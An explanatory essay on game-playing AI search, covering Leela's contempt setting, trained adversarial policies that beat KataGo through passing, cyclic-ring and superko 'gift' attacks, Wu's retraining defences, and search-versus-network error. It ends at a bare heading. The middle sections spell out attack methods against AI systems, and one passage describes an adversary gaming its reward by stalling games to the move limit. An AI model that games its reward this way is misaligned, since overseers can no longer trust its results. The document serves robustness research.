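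The chess program Leela Chess Zero has a setting called contempt, for use against weaker opponents. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, describes it as telling the program that the opponent is rated, say, 400 points lower and asking for openings that maximise the chance of winning. Leela's network predicts separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Contempt adjusts these for the players' assumed ratings, and the search maximises the adjusted result. With this setting, Leela tends to choose sharper positions, where a weaker player has more chances to go wrong. The search is as strong as before, so it still finds tactics that players at the assumed ratings would miss.

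A user can choose a contempt setting that doesn't match what they want. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that version 0.30 relied on ratings from matches between engines, which differ from ordinary ratings. To simulate a player rated 2,700 against one rated 2,300, a user had to enter 2,750 and 2,550. Sadler had entered 2,700 and 2,300 at half strength, which was roughly equivalent to 2,300 against 1,950 in the corrected version. The program therefore favored riskier play than Sadler probably intended. The developers say its suggestions at extreme settings usually have some justification but won't be sound at the highest level.

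A tester also has to check which objective the displayed evaluation reflects. Leela can use contempt to choose moves but report an ordinary evaluation of them. KataGo's automatic handicap adjustment affects its play but not its analysis output. A tester who relies on the reported winning chance could then mistake a deliberate choice for a blunder.

### When the search and the network have different objectives

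Contempt does not change the policy, which learned the usual main lines from games without contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) recommends searching at least 10,000 positions, because with fewer the program may just suggest those lines.

This happens because PUCT pulls the search towards the policy's prior, as Grill and colleagues found. A short search mostly follows the objective used to train the policy, but the longer it runs, the more it follows the new setting.

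More search doesn't correct values that come from the old objective. In the Armageddon example, the first move's 60% chance of a draw comes from games in which both sides valued a draw at half a win. Changing the draw's value to −1 makes the search avoid those draws, but doesn't show how often White would win by playing on instead of accepting a draw. If play moves towards the new objective as simulations increase, the policy was limiting it. If the program still chooses badly after a long search, the values are the more likely cause.

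Retraining for the new objective may not be enough either. Leela's developers tried a training run on only Armageddon games and also a setting for the value of a draw. The setting had little effect on opening choice, and results in Armageddon suffered because White has too small a chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position.

In *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) tried a larger change of objective. They took evaluation functions trained to win and used them in a search that aimed for a close game, so that people could enjoy playing against the program. Their first version chose moves whose value was nearest to zero, assuming the opponent would play to win. It lost far too often, probably because zero lies on the boundary between winning and losing, so a small evaluation error can turn an intended draw into a loss. Their second version aimed for the smallest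 positive result and accepted a negative one only when it found nothing better. Across seven board games, one variant's average results were close to balanced.

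## Blind spots that training leaves in the network

A program can have the right objective and still lose because its network misjudges the position. Self-play is poor at exposing such errors when both players share them. Researchers found errors of this kind in KataGo by training an opponent that beats it in nearly every game. A beginner can beat this opponent, even though KataGo is far stronger than any human.

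### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze the weights of KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 and trained a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and learned by AlphaZero's method with a few changes.

1. It played its training games against the frozen KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from the positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the purpose was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
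2. Its search chose the adversary's own moves in the usual way but drew the opponent's moves from KataGo's policy. The tree therefore followed what KataGo would probably play, even where a good player would play something else.
3. It met opponents of increasing strength, since a random network would lose every game to a strong one. It began with early versions of KataGo and moved on once it won often enough. Later stages gave KataGo more and more simulations, up to 131,072 per move.

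A tester who wants to repeat this must be able to run the victim's network on any position, but doesn't need to see its weights.

An opponent that beats KataGo may just be better at Go, so a win alone doesn't prove that KataGo has a blind spot. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a case where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human, and that human beats the adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds a test based on human judgement, which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point and, without hindsight, consistently get a much better result.

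Some weaknesses are easy to find. A script that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. This script and the other simple ones that Wang and colleagues tried stopped working well once KataGo used four simulations per move.

AlphaZero is also vulnerable to trained adversaries. Wang and colleagues describe a parallel experiment in which Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to attack a private replica of AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move. Because the replica had never played a human, its strength is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' estimates at 800 simulations range from one of the top 300 players to slightly better than any human, so the KataGo results are clearer evidence about superhuman play.

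### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the adversary overwhelmingly.

The adversary claims one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is too strong for them to survive. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Tromp-Taylor scoring leaves the scattered stones on the board and gives a player an empty area only if no enemy stone borders it. The scattered stones therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary keeps its corner.

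Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move on the board, its value output always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points at that stage when it was one move away from losing by 86.3, an error of about 221 points. The adversary's own network predicted the final scores almost exactly, which shows that such networks can judge these positions.

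Wang and colleagues defended KataGo by stopping it from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory that the opponent could never take. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But in some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The defended program has to play there and loses the stones.

### How far the rules are to blame

Human players would have removed the stray stones as dead and awarded KataGo the game. In a discussion of *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the attack abuses a technicality of computer Go, and that KataGo was built to play by human rules. The commenter later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had seemed.

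KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and that its operators had selected, so the objection is wrong about what KataGo was built for. All the rules it trained under score the board automatically, and the network receives the current rules as an input. Wang and colleagues used a variant of Tromp-Taylor and switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. Wu, KataGo's developer, told them that this exact variant made up a few percent of the training data. The share could be as high as 20% if it includes variants whose differences don't matter here. Wu also reproduced the weakness independently.

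The mistake is so damaging because of the scoring rules; under human scoring, the same pass would do no harm. But the mistake comes from the network, which was given the rule but did not apply it. The search applies the rule easily because two passes end the game and the program then counts the board exactly. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that even a little search defeats the attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had 8 simulations per move. A version of the adversary that used more compute to simulate KataGo's search as well won 88% of games at 8 simulations but only 8% at 16.

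### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against a version of KataGo that could no longer pass early. It found a weakness that remains even when KataGo runs very long searches.

In Go, a player captures a group by filling its last liberty (an empty point next to it). The second adversary first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move but plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then captures the ring, which decides the game.

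| KataGo's simulations per move | Ban on early passing | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move in these games, and giving it more did not help. KataGo is already superhuman at 128 simulations per move, and running ten million takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The sample was only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate against KataGo at ten million simulations could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even 58% would be remarkable.

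This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used more compute, which lowers the share to 10%. A version of the adversary with about half as much training won 94% of its games at 4,096 simulations.

The adversary is a very weak Go player. The same novice beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the server KGS and ended at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. By the Elo formula, winning 97.3% of games against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo. No single rating can describe a player who beats KataGo and loses to beginners, so a rating earned against ordinary opponents can't reveal this kind of weakness.

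A person can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, which ran KataGo. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. KataGo and Leela Zero both lost to Pelrine while running 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, SAI and Tencent's FineArt.

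The human wins show that the weakness involves a kind of shape rather than one memorised sequence of moves, and that KataGo is not the only program that has it. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF, but it had never played either before, and its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo.

### What the value output forecasts during such a game

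In games it loses to the adversary, KataGo's value output gives it a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The forecast then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring of stones, though in some games it swings back and forth first. The adversary's forecasts are less confident and change more gradually.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo played Black with 1,600 simulations per move. Before move 10 it rated its chances of winning above 90%, which was reasonable because the adversary had opened badly. The adversary began its inside group at move 20 and started to enclose KataGo's surrounding stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved this ring of stones and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

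A tester who watched only KataGo's forecast would have no warning, because the forecast is confident in these positions, just as it is when KataGo is really winning. Comparing the forecast with results over many games, or with the forecast of a second network that has trained on such positions, could reveal the error.

### Training on the attacks

Wu began to repair the fault in December 2022. Wu spent several hours selecting positions from the attack by hand, then had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from them. Many of the positions came in several versions, with the same ring but different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original adversary won 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, down from 100%.

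Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. It won 47% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move and 7 of 40 when KataGo ran 100,000, again by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations, even though KataGo had by then trained on such positions for a year. Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%. After only 293 further GPU-days of training, another adversary won 75% of its games by getting KataGo to form larger, oblong rings.

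Tseng and colleagues also automated the contest between KataGo and its adversaries. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. After nine rounds it usually beat every adversary it had trained against if it had at least 16 simulations per move, but it lost to a tenth adversary that it had not trained against.

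| Defended program | Attacker's total training, relative to the program's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | Attacker's wins at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |

The nine rounds gave KataGo some protection. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries that had never encountered the intermediate versions. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 simulations but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds also lowered KataGo's ordinary strength by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 simulations.

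Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defences took 282. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo safe. Nine rounds are too few to show whether that would take a hundred attacks or a million.

### The gift attack

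One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries exploited a weakness that does not involve rings. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, and its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. In a game described in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary played White and prepared three places where this could happen. KataGo gave away two stones at move 193 and again at move 215, which revived White's largest dead group.

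The network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but Wu found that its raw outputs in these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed. Wu's explanation is that the exact version of superko makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The same shape also appears in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless. The network has probably learned that the shape is safe and treats it as safe even in the one case where it isn't.

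This error plays out in only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than the cyclic one. The adversary's win rate dropped sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 simulations. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network at 512 simulations.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

All the programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably used convolutional networks. To test whether this design caused the losses, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer on self-play games for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that with 32,768 simulations per move, it played about as well as the best humans. With somewhat more search, it won two of three games against professionals.

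The original cyclic adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 simulations. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 simulations. Pelrine also beat the transformer and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack with a ring.

Tseng and colleagues also built an 11×11 position with a ring in which Black is winning. At 512 simulations, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and did not fade as the program got stronger.

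These results don't show whether KataGo's own transformers, which joined its public training run in August 2026, still misjudge rings. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is a convolutional one from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published an attack on the 2026 networks. The 2024 transformer is a reason to expect that the new design alone won't remove the weakness, but that program learned without any of Wu's hand-picked positions, had only 16 layers and received far less training than KataGo.

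Anyone can test whether KataGo misjudges rings of stones, since its networks are public. A tester would construct pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. In each pair, one position would contain a complete ring and the other a broken one, but the winner and the best move would be the same. A large difference between the raw network's values for the two positions would reveal the fault. The rings should include sizes and shapes unlike those in the published attacks, because KataGo may have trained on the published ones. If the values agree, the next step is to train a new adversary, since the pairs cover only the rings that the tester thought of.

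### Why the network misjudges rings

In the discussion of the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that large rings of stones whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Professional games decided by one are rare enough to make the Go news. Self-play therefore produces few results from which the network could learn to judge whether such rings are safe.

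Wu's hypothesis is that the network is so confident that the ring is safe because it has learned a method of judging groups that fails on loops. Rarity alone doesn't explain that confidence. To tell whether a group is in danger, the network must count liberties that may lie far apart. A convolutional layer can pass information only between neighbours, so the count might travel along the group, with each stone adding the liberties it touches. The count stops when it reaches the end of a group, but on a ring it can keep going round and add the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties could then look as if it had six or nine, and so seem too safe to need defending.

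Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and almost every game contains examples.

Several observations fit this account. Wu points out in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo consistently fails life-and-death problems that involve a large ring, though it solves similar problems without one. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's network on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring, and many versions of the network evaluated the two very differently. The difference was clearest in a few channels (each a set of internal values, one for each point on the board) at layer 26 of about 40. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. Moving another stone when the ring was already broken barely affected these channels.

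This shows that the network responds to the ring itself, but not that it counts liberties twice. The transformer result complicates that hypothesis, because a transformer doesn't need to pass a count from stone to stone. It may still learn a similar shortcut, since the shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of games.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that these blind spots come from self-play, which the convolutional and transformer programs have in common. A program has little reason to explore unusual positions when its opponent has the same strength and judges positions the same way. One of the transformer's professional games supports this explanation. The transformer lost after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening sequence. Early versions of KataGo, which used a convolutional network, also misplayed it until Wu added example positions by hand.

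But training on more rings doesn't automatically teach the network to understand rings in general. The nine-round KataGo met cyclic attacks in 18% of its training games and still lost to new variants. Wu's explanation is that fights over rings vary as much as ordinary capturing races. The ring can be large or small, the group inside it alive or dead, and every group involved can have a different number of liberties. Self-play explores ordinary races thoroughly, but little of what the network learns from them seems to carry over to rings. Each adversary settles on one or two kinds of ring that beat the network, so training against it teaches the network only about those.

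### A wrong belief or a wrong aim

KataGo's failure could come from incorrectly forecasting the game's result or from choosing moves based on something other than the result. The evidence strongly suggests that the forecast is wrong.

KataGo's moves are consistent with its forecasts. When it leaves the ring undefended, its value output indicates a nearly certain win, so it has no reason to use a move to defend a group that looks safe. When a longer search uncovers the danger, KataGo often switches to the saving move, as a program that plays to win should when it gets better information.

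Rings are rare in KataGo's ordinary games, which is evidence against a preference for rings, although such a preference would also explain the losses. In one of Pelrine's wins, completing the ring was the best move available, so KataGo needed no special preference for rings to play it. An excessive preference for points is more plausible, since KataGo's search gives some weight to the score, but it would not explain why Leela Zero, which trained only on wins and losses, loses in the same way.

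The passing attack is the hardest to identify as a blind spot, because a program whose objective was to win by human scoring would pass in the same way. However, human scoring never determined a result in KataGo's training, so the network would have had to learn that objective from games in which following it led to losses. A simpler explanation is that passing with a large lead was nearly always safe in training, and the network failed to recognise an exception. The gift attack can also be explained without a different objective, because giving away two stones gains KataGo nothing under any version of the rules.

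The cyclic weakness counts as a misaligned objective under the broad definition, because the search maximises a value that treats doomed rings of stones as safe, and in those positions that value differs from the chance of winning. But calling the weakness an objective doesn't improve the prediction that KataGo will misjudge rings, and it could mislead a tester into expecting KataGo to seek them out.

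The adversary that discovered the gift attack, by contrast, developed a habit that came from its reward. Tseng and colleagues limited its training games to 900 moves and scored the unfinished board of any game that reached the limit. The adversary learned to drag out many games with long ko fights, since stalling could earn reward even when it would have lost if play had continued. When Tseng and colleagues began to count these games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. When they penalized these games more heavily than any normal defeat, the share fell to zero.

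In that case, the researchers had to correct the reward. KataGo's reward already penalises the loss of a ring, and a harsher penalty would not help a network that forecasts a win. The network needs examples from which it can learn to forecast better. The success of such examples is consistent with the other evidence of a wrong belief, but does not prove it alone, because further training can also change an aim.

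Errors in one network can still give another system the wrong objective. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* warns of this for learned reward models, networks that score another system's behaviour during its training. If the reward model overrates some kind of behaviour as badly as KataGo overrates rings, training will reward that behaviour, and the second system may become very good at producing it. The Go experiments don't test this directly, because the adversary earned its reward by winning, not by scoring well on KataGo's value output. They do show that training can find a blind spot that professionals and enthusiasts had not learned to exploit reliably in years of play.

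## Whether search corrects the network's errors or exploits them

A longer search sometimes leads KataGo to save a ring of stones that it would abandon after a shorter one, but the cyclic adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. The alignment researcher Alex Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen disagree about whether AlphaZero optimises its reward, which in a board game is the final result. The practical question behind their dispute is how far a tester can rely on search to correct a network's errors.

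Turner thinks that rewards shape a system during training, but that the trained system need not aim at them. Turner applies this view even to AlphaZero, which runs a search that maximises a score, because the score comes from a learned evaluator, the network's value output. According to Turner, training an evaluator on rewards and then strengthening it with a search that uses the same evaluator doesn't guarantee that the whole system aims at reward. It could aim at something that accompanied reward in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner accepts that a program would optimise reward if most of its power came from searching over true rewards, for instance by working backwards from the end of every possible game, but denies that AlphaZero is such a program.

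Gwern replies that MCTS finds the best move if it runs long enough. As the tree grows, more of its lines end in real game results, and once they all do, the evaluator's mistakes no longer affect the choice of move. If the evaluator overrates captures, a longer search finds the ones that lose. On this view the network is a cache of earlier search results, which saves the program from repeating those searches but doesn't change what it computes. Training also corrects the value estimates, because they come from rewards and are updated with the results of later games. Gwern adds that programs of this kind play safe when ahead and gamble when behind, as one would expect if only winning earned a reward.

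The two writers disagree about searches that stop before the end of the game, as nearly all searches in chess and Go do. They agree that a complete search of the real game would choose moves by their real result. Playing style can't settle the disagreement, because a value output that forecasts wins accurately would produce the same moves whether or not the search reached the end of the game.

### How much searching convergence takes

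Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise two results about UCT, the most widely used form of MCTS. UCT has no prior, and at each position it picks the move with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N(a)}}$$

where $N$ counts the visits to the position and $N(a)$ the visits to the move. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT identifies the best move in the limit. A year later, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed that in the worst case the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

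PUCT should converge too if the game is finite and every legal move has a nonzero prior probability, because it never stops revisiting neglected moves and so eventually reaches the end of every line. The share of visits going to bad moves shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a position's average value approaches that of its best move, which means Gwern is right about the limit.

A real search in Go can examine only a small fraction of the game tree. The first three moves alone allow about 47 million sequences, more than nine times the number of evaluations that AlphaZero could run for one move in a chess match. The search therefore relies on the network's forecasts for most of the tree.

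*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero with exact solutions of two small games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar and try to avoid the poisoned square. AlphaZero played both games strongly, but again not perfectly.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten moves are all worth 0.20, and the network's estimate of each has a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten estimates averages 0.35, which is 0.15 too high, because the move with the highest estimate is usually one the network has overestimated. The average excess would be 0.06 with two moves and 0.25 with a hundred.

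When ten moves are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimate does not weaken play, although the program's forecast is then too high. It leads to worse play when the network's estimates are more accurate for some moves than for others. Suppose one move is familiar from training and has a true value of 0.20, which the network estimates exactly. The other nine are unfamiliar, with a true value of 0 and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. The highest of those nine estimates averages 0.30 and exceeds 0.20 in 79% of cases, so a program that simply played the move with the highest estimate would choose a worse move that often.

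MCTS has a defence, since it averages many evaluations below each move. If a share $\rho$ of the error variance is common to all the positions below a move, the average of $n$ evaluations has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single evaluation. Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs from one position to the next.

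| Evaluations behind each unfamiliar move | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance that a worse move looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 79% |
| 100, with unrelated errors | 0.02 | Almost none |
| 100, with half the error variance shared | 0.14 | 53% |

The second row supports Gwern's argument, because more search corrects the network long before the search reaches the end of the game. The third row is closer to KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, where the same misjudgement keeps recurring as long as the ring is on the board.

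The prior gives some protection even in the worst case, where every simulation through a move returns the same wrong value and averaging doesn't help. For example, the familiar move might have a prior of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, with one of the nine falsely valued at 0.30. If PUCT's constant is 1.1 and unvisited moves count as 0, the search spends about 500 simulations on the familiar move before it tries any other. It then finds the overrated move and gives it nearly all further visits, but that move does not become the most visited until a little after simulation 1,000. A program that runs 800 simulations therefore plays the good move, while one that runs 2,000 plays the bad one.

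The prior therefore delays the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the penalty for deviating from the prior weakens as simulations accumulate. It would also delay a move whose value of 0.30 was correct, since PUCT can't distinguish a correct estimate from an overestimate.

In a two-player game, the opponent's turns should also offset some of the bias. The search picks the opponent's replies by how bad they look for the player, which favours underestimates of the player's position. A single-player video game has no such turns, so overestimates can add up at every step. This may be one reason longer searches help MuZero more in Go than in Atari.

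How a search combines estimates also matters. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) builds on the finding that averages underestimate the value of best play, because they include visits to inferior moves, while maxima overestimate it. The paper proposes a power mean, whose exponent sets where the estimate falls between the average and the maximum. For two equally visited moves worth 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.40, the maximum is 0.60, and the power mean with exponent 2 is 0.45.

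According to *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this overestimation in Q-learning in 1993. The paper finds the same effect in language models that build an answer step by step and keep the partial answers a scoring model rates highest. Beyond a certain number of candidates, considering more makes the result worse. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that keeping several partial solutions helps because a good one drops out only if several bad ones outscore it. It argues that MCTS can help further where it makes the scores more reliable, but that selection will still amplify the remaining errors.

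### Atari programs that played worse with a perfect simulator

Hand-built examples can exaggerate a mechanism's importance. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) tested this one on real networks in *Improve Agents without Retraining*. They added a search, without retraining, to published Atari players that had learned by Rainbow, an improved form of Q-learning. The search tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth in an exact copy of the game, scored each one by adding the rewards along the way to the network's value at the end, and played the first action of the best sequence.

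Every position and reward in the search was correct, but scores still fell in many games, in some cases to the level of random play. They fell especially far when the search looked only one action ahead.

In one example from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the ball was falling to the left, and the network without search correctly favored moving left. When the search evaluated the positions one step later, the position after moving left had the lowest value. That value was reasonable, since the player was about to lose the ball. The values after the other actions should have been low too, but the trained player had seldom taken those actions in such a situation, and the network gave the resulting positions values closer to average, so the search moved right.

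These are off-policy positions, which the trained player would rarely reach by its own choices. Hallak and colleagues measured the network's error by comparing its value for an action with the value recalculated one step later. In Breakout, the error was 1.5 times as large for actions the network didn't rate highest as for the one it did. In Frostbite, a game with 18 actions, it was twice as large. The one-step search chose the same action as the original player in only 18% of positions in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

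They also derived how large the unfair advantage of unfamiliar actions should be. Let $\sigma_o$ be the standard deviation of the network's error after its preferred action and $\sigma_e$ the larger one after any other. With $A$ actions and a search of depth $d$, the advantage is approximately

$$\sqrt{2\log A}\,\left(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\right) - \frac{\sigma_e-\sigma_o}{2}$$

before discounting. At depth four and with the measured error ratios, this comes to about 1.9 times $\sigma_o$ in Breakout, which has 4 actions, and 5.0 times $\sigma_o$ in Frostbite. Frostbite was the game that suffered most. The derivation assumes normally distributed errors and rewards that give no help in telling actions apart, so it describes a bad case.

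When they subtracted this advantage from every sequence that began with an action the network didn't prefer, scores rose with search depth in all the games they tested. Scores often more than doubled, and in BeamRider they reached about five times the original. They had tuned the size of the correction, and in Asteroids the uncorrected search did just as well. But the network and the simulator were the same as before, so the earlier losses came from the way the search used the values.

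Training with the search removes the mismatch, because the network then learns from the positions that the search leads to. In a separate experiment, Hallak and colleagues trained new players for two days with searches one to four actions deep, and in three of five games the score rose with every added step. AlphaZero also trains with its search, and a policy guides that search, so the mismatch should affect it less than it did the Rainbow players. However, this protection may not extend to a search that is much longer than the one used in training, or built differently.

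### MuZero with longer searches and without its prior

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero agents with 10 to 50 simulations per move, then tested them with up to 625 on seven tasks, excluding Go. At 625 simulations, the agents scored a median of 4.7 percentage points below their normal level. That drop is more than half the 7.4 points that ordinary search gained over no search in the same tests. With more simulations, scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, fell in Minipacman, and showed no clear trend in the other four tasks.

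When an exact simulator replaced the learned model, scores rose with the number of simulations in every task except Hero, which suggests that errors in the model had caused at least part of the decline. In Ms. Pac-Man the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but the simulator held information that no player could see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Across all seven tasks, the median gain over normal play was only about 2 points.

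They then replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines every move at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy, passed the highest value up the tree instead of the average, and played the move with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the exact simulator, which left the value output as the only learned part in use. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations can evaluate each one once. Playing the action with the highest value was much worse than following the policy without search.

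The collapse shows that the values were unreliable for actions to which the policy gave low probability. Ignoring the prior may not have been the only cause, because the new search also used maximum values instead of averages and chose actions by value instead of visit count. He and colleagues found that search with the true model still worked without the prior, but they estimated values by random play, so errors in the learned values could not affect the search.

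Hamrick and colleagues also note that depth-limited MCTS converges to the same answer as breadth-first search. With few simulations it stays near the policy, and with more it approaches the move with the highest learned value at the depth limit. Their agents' ordinary searches had no such limit, but when a depth-limited search can't reach the end of the game, adding simulations makes the problem worse.

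The maze tests show a milder form of this effect. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them either on new mazes from the same generator or on a standard maze of a different design. With the learned model, search improved scores slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores fell sharply beyond that. With the exact simulator, search helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, and play began to get worse only at 3,125 simulations. Even the best scores stayed well below what an agent could reach by training on the test mazes.

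The drop came earlier with the learned model than with the simulator because of errors in the model. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the drop with the simulator to errors in the values and the policy, since model errors can't explain it. The drop was gentler than with breadth-first search because the prior still kept most simulations on familiar moves.

### Values that contradict the policy

In these experiments, the policy was good, but the values would have misled it. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) looked for such contradictions in AlphaZero itself, whose training loss doesn't require the policy and the value to agree.

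The researchers began with noughts and crosses, which is small enough to check every legal position. After half a million training games, the program played optimally with search. Yet in about 4% of positions, the squared error of the network's value estimate was above 3, which means the network rated a won position below −0.73 or a lost one above 0.73. The errors were largest in positions rarely or never visited in training. In one example, the policy chose a move that won immediately while the value estimate predicted a loss.

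Search hides this fault from a tester who only watches games. When a win is one move away, the search reaches the real result as soon as it tries the move, so the wrong value for the current position does no harm. Gwern's argument accurately describes these cases.

To find more of these errors in larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play against itself using the moves its search rated least likely. They ran 100,000 such games each of Connect Four and a 4×4 version of noughts and crosses, then collected positions near the end with large value errors. This gave them 10,241 positions in noughts and crosses, with an average squared error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 2.36. A squared error of 2.63 means, for example, valuing a won position at −0.62 instead of 1. Because they kept only positions with large errors, these averages show how wrong the network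 can be but not how often.

Their measure of contradiction is less convincing. It turns the values of the available moves into probabilities, each proportional to $e^{v}$, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search policy and these probabilities. Since values run only from −1 to 1, these probabilities are always fairly even, so a policy that strongly favours one move differs from them even when the policy and the values are both right. In a Connect Four position where one of seven moves wins and the rest draw, a perfect policy and perfect values would give a divergence of 1.17. Grupen and colleagues report a lower average, 0.975, as evidence of contradiction in Connect Four. This also helps to explain why one of their networks, trained from random starting positions, scored badly on the measure despite having almost perfect values. The evidence for contradictions comes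 from the value errors and the individual examples.

Two changes to training reduced the errors. The program sometimes chose its training moves by looking one step ahead with its values, so it played out the consequences of its own errors. For each position, it also trained on the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy that it valued most differently from the original. In the collected positions, the average squared error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in the 4×4 game and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. Neither change slowed learning.

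### When more search hurts although every evaluation is right

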